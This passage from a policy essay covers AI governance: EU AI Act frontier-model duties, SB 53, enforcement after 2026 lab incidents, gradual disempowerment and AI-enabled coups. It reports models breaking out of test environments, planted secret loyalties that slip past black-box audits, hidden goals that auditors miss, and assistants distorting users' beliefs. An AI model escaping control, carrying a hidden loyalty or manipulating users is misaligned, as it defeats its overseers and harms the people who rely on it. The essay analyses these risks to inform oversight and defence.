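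This is close to what Anthropic does in its risk reports, and it has the same weakness, because the company chooses its own criteria for "acceptable", though it must justify them. It improves on a purely voluntary report because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the company's assessment before release and can question it. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

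The experts who led drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the Commission did not adjust it, the AI Office could spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier.

### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose one company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and another has developed one of the world's most capable language models. Their main duties are quite different:

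| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Testing, systemic-risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Start date | December 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who gets the information | Mainly the employer | Mainly the AI Office |
| Stopping the system | The employer's staff must be able to stop it | No explicit requirement for a stop button |
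| Catastrophes the duties address | Almost none | Weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

The employer must also tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. This helps applicants challenge a rejection but has no obvious effect on the risk of a pandemic.

If the hiring tool runs on the frontier model, both sets of rules apply, one to the tool's provider and the other to the model's. The employer's stop button still controls only the employer's tool, so pressing it would not stop the model from running elsewhere. A recruiter would also have no reason to press it if the danger were in the model developer's own laboratory.

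The high-risk duties also apply to safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, where they can prevent much greater harm than they can when a system draws up a shortlist. Research that makes these systems robust and lets operators stop them safely could prevent a major accident, even if nobody thinks of it as catastrophic-risk research. But the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so neither set of duties would apply to the automated weapons in a "flash war".

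Gradual loss of human influence also falls largely outside both sets of rules. The provision on automation bias comes closest, because it is meant to keep people from deferring to a machine without thinking. But it applies to the staff overseeing one system, and the worry is that a whole society could become dependent on many systems that each work well.

### American and Chinese approaches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report that its list of what makes AI trustworthy covers reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Nothing on the list specifically concerns weapons or loss of control, but the framework also recommends that when a system presents catastrophic risks, developers safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage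 those risks. To follow this recommendation, a developer would need to know how to recognize such risks.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to provide this for general-purpose models. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* builds on NIST's framework and adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, the ability to deceive people, and loss of understanding and control of a system in real use.

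The list also includes correlated failures of robustness and correlated bias, which are ordinary trustworthiness problems on a larger scale. A flaw that makes one hospital's system unreliable is a local problem, but if thousands of hospitals run the same model, those systems could all fail at once. This possibility weakens the independence assumption in Critch's calculation about a million operations, and it is one of the better reasons to think that work on ordinary reliability also reduces catastrophic risk.

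Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. A company that tracks only its benchmark scores could easily neglect such risks. However, the profile is voluntary, and the companies whose models had the most serious problems would have to do the most work to follow it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers both trustworthy AI and catastrophic risk. One of its principles pairs trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. The framework considers the risks that AI could escape human control or make knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, alongside more familiar problems such as bias and data leaks. It avoids the EU's sharp division between systems and models, but it is guidance and creates no enforceable duties.

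California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, leaves out most of the trustworthiness agenda. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

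These numbers are much lower than the scale of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about, which is sensible in a law meant to prevent the larger event. They are also easier to apply than the EU's "significant impact". But the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes damage that accumulates through many small failures. A society might slowly lose control of its institutions without ever having an incident that met the definition.

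SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents. One provision requires them to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. No one is known to have been injured in the 2026 intrusions, so that provision would not have covered them. The intrusions were useful warnings because they did so little damage, and a rule that requires reports only after an injury would miss many such warnings.

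### No duty to look inside the model

None of these laws or frameworks requires a developer to explain a model's internal computations. The Act's duties for high-risk systems concern whether people can interpret an output. Under Article 14, interpretation tools need only be taken into account where they are available. A developer could comply by documenting what a system's scores mean, how accurate they are and when not to rely on them.

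NIST's list does include "explainable and interpretable", but "interpretable" has a different meaning there. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord explain that it refers to what an output means in the context of the system's purpose. A credit score can be interpretable in this sense even if nobody understands the network that produced it.

The European expert group suggested substitutes for cases where a full explanation is impossible, such as documenting the data and processes behind a decision and letting auditors examine them. These substitutes are reasonable for a disputed loan decision but would be much less useful for finding an AI system's hidden goal, which might leave no trace in the documents a developer thinks to keep.

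Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", so if internal audits eventually became a reliable and standard method, a regulator could argue that a developer should use them. They are not yet reliable, since auditors who used natural language autoencoders without seeing the training data usually missed even a planted goal. Barrett and colleagues likewise leave interpretability methods suited to large language models for future versions of their profile. A legal duty to explain a model's internals would currently require something developers cannot do, and might mainly lead them to write confident reports based on weak tools.

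More realistically, a regulator could require developers to let qualified outsiders run internal tests and publish how often the methods fail on models with known problems. That would make it easier to check premises that now depend on a company's word, though it would not guarantee that a model was safe.

### Enforcement after the intrusions

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the EU had sent the first information requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

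Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as they had done in the intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more cautious response from the Commission, which said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any EU-based organisations.

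Any case under the EU AI Act will have to deal with an exemption for research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 3(63) leaves models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" out of the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the Act's scope. On this reading, the Act does not yet cover a model that escapes during testing before release, however capable it is. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers such models.

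Other arguments suggest that the law covers some work before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The voluntary Code also covers a model's whole life, including development before release, though it cannot widen the law. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

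Under the European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a company builds into its own systems and uses only for internal processes sometimes does not count as placed on the market, and so can fall outside the Act. This exception does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. That limit seems most relevant when staff use an unreleased model for real work. It is less clear that a model still being tested has been put into service.

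*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. This matters for the OpenAI case because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

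The answer may therefore differ between models. One of the models in Anthropic's four incidents was also an internal research model, so the exemption could well apply to it. The exemption would be much harder to apply to Mythos 5 in UK AISI's July test, because Anthropic had already released both that model and its public version, Fable 5. But a government body ran that test, which raises the separate question of how responsible a developer is for someone else's test.

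A broad exemption would leave a serious gap. All six pathways in Anthropic's April risk report begin with use inside the company, and the most capable models usually stay in-house for some time before release. American states have started to address this. According to Huxiu, SB 53 counts later retraining towards its computing threshold, and an Illinois law explicitly regulates development. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits indirectly control what happens earlier.

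### Foundation or distraction

Rules on catastrophic risk need regulators with legal powers and staff, reporting channels, and companies that keep proper records. Laws on trustworthy AI may help to build these. Political support is easier to get when the immediate purpose is to protect job applicants and borrowers than when it is to prevent an event that has never happened. The EU's rules for frontier models came into force as part of a law that grew out of the 2019 guidelines, and the AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. This fits Critch's argument that demands for fairness and accountability can prepare the way for demands about extinction.

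The frontier rules can operate without the older ones, so the history is weaker evidence than it looks. The EU's frontier rules took effect before its high-risk duties, which it postponed without postponing enforcement against frontier models. California passed a law on catastrophic risk without first adopting anything like the EU's rules for high-risk systems. UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, yet the Code's chairs praise it for recruiting leading technical experts, so technical capacity evidently doesn't have to come from trustworthiness law. But UK AISI cannot fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

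The opposing argument is that trustworthiness law takes up the time of scarce experts. Few people can judge whether a frontier model's safety tests are sound, and in 2025 the Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, out of a total of 200 working on the Act. They complained that nobody in the Office was assigned to track frontier developments. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role. This could leave its experts less time for each task if its staff does not grow as well. Companies may also be tempted to present extensive paperwork on fairness and documentation as evidence that a model is safe in every respect.

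No one knows how much diversion happens in practice. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and a specialist in employment discrimination could not easily switch to testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The conflict is more serious inside the AI Office, where the same few technical experts might have to choose between checking a developer's claims about loss of control and answering questions about far less dangerous products.

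## Catastrophes that obedient systems would still allow

The new laws on frontier AI mostly deal with systems that malfunction, escape control or help criminals. Even if none of that happened, and every AI system did what its owner wanted, rarely made mistakes and acted for reasons its owner could find out, people could still gradually lose influence over their societies, and a small group could still use AI to seize power.

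### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control over these systems, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore people completely. If AI does the work instead, people may still vote and choose what to buy but lose much of the influence they had because they were needed.

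In the economy, the process could begin with ordinary competition. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and rivals that keep their staff lose customers. Without jobs or wages, the replaced workers can no longer influence production by striking or through what they buy. Later, AI also becomes better than managers at deciding what to invest in, and companies whose managers still make those decisions fall behind. The owners may still collect the profits, but they understand less and less of what their companies do.

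States depend on people in a similar way. A government that mistreats its citizens risks losing tax revenue, and in extreme cases its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Both risks are smaller for a government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for its administration and policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or other resources and so depends less on its citizens' work.

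*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples in this comparison and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive fairly generous benefits. But they have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens do not automatically lose political influence when their country has oil wealth.

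Culture is the least obvious case. So far, people have created and passed on nearly all stories, beliefs and customs, so customs that ruined everyone who followed them tended to die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though otherwise fairly sceptical, considers it a great point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI produced most culture and people's labour no longer mattered, harmful beliefs could spread without this check.

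People might be able to correct any one of these changes. Voters can demand regulation when the economy harms them, and they can strike or protest when the government does. Kulveit and colleagues think that the three systems would make each other harder to correct. Rich AI companies could influence politics, a government that depended on their taxes would hesitate to restrict them, and AI-generated media would affect what citizens thought about the companies and the government.

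Relying on one system to compensate for another can also be risky. People might accept mass unemployment because the state promises to tax AI and pay everyone an income. They could be comfortable, but they would depend entirely on the state when it needed them least. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper on losing control to an AI adviser, distinguishes steering from luck, where someone who receives rewards whatever they do is lucky rather than steering.

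AI systems could cause widespread job losses while obeying their owners. Every business owner could want people to keep their jobs and still tell an AI system to cut costs, because a company that held back alone would ruin itself without preventing job losses elsewhere. Aligning each system with its owner does not solve this problem, because it arises from the combined actions of many people and systems.

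The result would be an existential catastrophe only if people could not recover their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not prove either loss, since we depend on electricity and still decide how to use it.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

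*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster and deliberate route, in which heads of state, military commanders or executives of AI companies could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle.

To see how much difference this could make, suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

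0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

Real accomplices do not decide independently, since a soldier's willingness to join a coup depends a lot on who seems to be winning. So the true difference is probably smaller, but could still be very large.

Using a thousand copies of an AI model would not restore the protection. A thousand soldiers each decide whether to obey, but copies of one model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so whoever trains the model would in effect decide for all of them.

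Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. The simplest is that a leader openly replaces people with systems built to obey that leader. Law and custom may offer little protection, because a commander-in-chief is supposed to command the army, and nobody has had to decide what an army of machines should do if the commander attacks the constitution.

Another danger is a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as a deliberately instilled, undisclosed tendency in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. It may appear only in response to a fixed trigger, or the model may judge when and how to help. An engineer could put such a loyalty into a system that a government later used throughout its army. If AI systems then helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

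*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that one deployed frontier model consistently consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can give one person's opinions special weight, though the behavior is not necessarily a secret loyalty, because it may have been unintended.

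The third danger is exclusive access. A company or government with a much more capable system than anyone else's could use it to plan operations, break into computers, design weapons or influence the public. Restricting powerful models to a few approved organisations helps to prevent misuse by outsiders, but a strict enough restriction on a capable enough model creates this problem.

Better control of AI systems could make a coup more likely. Plotters cannot rely on an unreliable or misaligned model to do what they ask or to keep the plot secret. Research that makes the model follow its operator's instructions exactly would also remove this obstacle to a coup.

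### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People can disagree about who should control even a fully controllable system. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

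The Pentagon relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August 2026, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

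The Pentagon sees a supplier's ability to change or restrict a model as reducing the military's control over it, while Anthropic sees that ability as a safeguard against uses it considers dangerous. Making Claude easier to control would not settle this, because the two sides would still disagree about whose instructions should take priority. The ISO/IEC specification on controllability does not settle it either, because it leaves open who the controller is.

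Neither letting a software company limit how a government uses its AI nor letting the government use it for "all lawful purposes" is obviously safe. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and it would be strange for a private business to have the last word on national defence. But a limit of "all lawful purposes" protects people only as well as the law does. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when watching everyone would have taken an impossible number of staff, and AI could remove that practical limit without any change in the law.

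On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case concerns procurement law and two disputed uses of AI, so it is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup. But a court has now treated a developer's continuing influence over a model as a danger in itself, which may discourage other developers from asking for limits on how their models are used.

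### Research that still helps

Methods for finding hidden goals should also help find secret loyalties. Unlike with an accidental goal, however, a company may not want to find a loyalty that its own executive planted, so the auditors need to come from outside and have enough access to be useful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty in small models. They found that questioning the models revealed almost nothing unless the auditors knew whom the loyalty favoured, but checking the training data did flag it.

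That result is encouraging only if the auditors see the real training data, and someone able to plant a loyalty might also be able to alter the records. The planted loyalty was also narrow, while *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* says the most worrying loyalties are those that are active in many situations or that let the model choose its own actions. Auditors probably have a better chance when a large company is looking for one rogue employee, who would have to deceive colleagues at several stages of training, than when the plotters run the company.

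Another approach is to train systems to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally. This makes a system less controllable in that it no longer does everything its owner says, but the system can refuse without resisting shutdown. A military system could decline to attack a parliament and still let its operators turn it off, which would preserve most of what Soares and colleagues wanted from corrigibility.

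Relying on a model to refuse to help with a coup has two difficulties. First, a coup rarely looks illegal to the people carrying out each step, and a leader may change the law or appoint friendly judges beforehand. Second, an owner who can retrain the model can remove the refusal. The refusal is therefore most useful if other people know about it and would notice its removal. For example, a legislature could require the armed forces to show independent inspectors which rules their systems follow and who has the authority to change them.

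Transparency to outsiders matters more here than explainability to the owner, because an explanation that only a head of state can read doesn't protect anyone else from that head of state. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers disclose what their systems can do and how they use them internally, and that several parties have access to the most powerful capabilities.

Sharing access makes a coup harder because no single group is far ahead, but it also increases the number of competitors, and competition drives gradual disempowerment. Strong central control could slow the replacement of people by AI, but whoever exercised that control would be very well placed to keep it. Research on refusals and secret loyalties involves less of this trade-off, which is a good reason to give it priority.

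### Whether people would notice and respond

Many people find gradual disempowerment hard to believe because it requires societies to let it happen. Jedlička (2026) develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly produce a political movement long before AI had replaced most workers.

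This is a good objection to treating the story as a forecast. The process would take years and harm a majority of voters, so there should be many opportunities to stop it. It is less clear that opposition would succeed. Strikes and tax revolts work because somebody needs the protesters' labour or money, and the process gradually removes that need. Resistance would therefore have to come fairly early, when the harm was still small and the benefits were obvious. Jedlička expects that the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

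The token tax is an example of early adaptation. It would tax the tokens that AI models process, and could replace some of the revenue that governments now get from taxing wages. Its proponents want governments to introduce it before losing the incentive to serve citizens. A country that introduced the tax alone might drive AI companies elsewhere, so an international agreement would work better. The tax would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because a state funded by it would still not need its citizens to work.

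AI itself might help people adapt. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, citizens and shareholders could find out that they were losing influence and use votes or courts to recover it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to aligned AI may be good, since hiring an excellent lawyer does not usually make someone less powerful.

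Good advice would help most where people do not understand what is happening, and less where the problem is competition. An adviser could correctly tell a company's owner that everyone would be better off if all companies kept more human staff, but that the owner would go bankrupt by doing so alone. The advisers would need to help their users reach agreements that bind everyone, which is possible but much harder than answering questions honestly.

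It is also unclear whether people would choose advisers that preserved their independence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. People may like deferring to an adviser. If so, companies that train models on users' immediate approval would tend to encourage deference, even if users later regretted it.

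None of these replies helps much against a sudden coup. If the plotters control the most capable system, public warnings from other people's advisers may come too late.

### Attempts to measure the process

The hardest objection to answer is that the theory is difficult to test. AI use would rise if people were losing influence, but it would also rise if they were getting a very useful tool. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators from the economy, culture and society. These are worth watching, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that most proposed measures do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may have lost control of their software or may just be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to find out which.

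In the largest attempt to measure something closer to disempowerment itself, Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, including the emojis and the time to send each message. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

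The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who submitted ratings may also have changed.

The study provides evidence about individual users but little about whether a government still needs its citizens. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish the two issues but suggest a link between them. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if the assistants distort what their users want, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody really holds. A very low rate of severe problems in private conversations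 is mildly reassuring about this, though the conversations that matter most would be those in which people run companies or write laws.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, measures power over collective decisions more directly. Moon and Boudreaux note that this power has no widely accepted measures yet. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

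Imagine a committee of five that decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

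Replacing the first person with an AI removes six of the ten ways people could decide something by themselves, although people still hold four of the five seats. After the third replacement, the two remaining people cannot decide anything without an AI member's agreement. Counting only the seats would make the change look much more gradual.

AI can also gain influence without a vote, by choosing which options reach the committee. Moon and Boudreaux include this in their model as "agenda control". In practice it would be hard to detect, as would human members approving whatever an AI adviser recommends, and the table would still show ten human coalitions.

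Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems or a single dictator, so the same measure could in principle register both a gradual loss of influence and a coup. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people if necessary. This test seems especially valuable because disempowerment is permanent only if people can't recover their influence. A government could try it now by running an automated office without its AI for a week.

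### The argument over delegation in November 2026

The leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about these questions in late November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said people should stay in charge. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), they warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

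Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

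In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern people and letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. But he says it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses and AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

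The distinction is reasonable for a single decision, since letting a car drive itself does not give it the power to govern. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that consists almost entirely of handing over tasks, each for a good reason. If AI already assesses taxes, drafts laws and advises every minister, it can end up governing without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic has already handed much of its own work to AI. According to The Straits Times, the company said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September and was speeding up the development of the next model.

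Wang's and Altman's position is also incomplete, because a country in which one person commanded every AI system would still have a human in charge. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes at least suggests which humans he means. That standard would help judge an attempted coup, but it would be less useful for a gradual loss of influence, in which people might still vote in fair elections for a government that no longer needed them.
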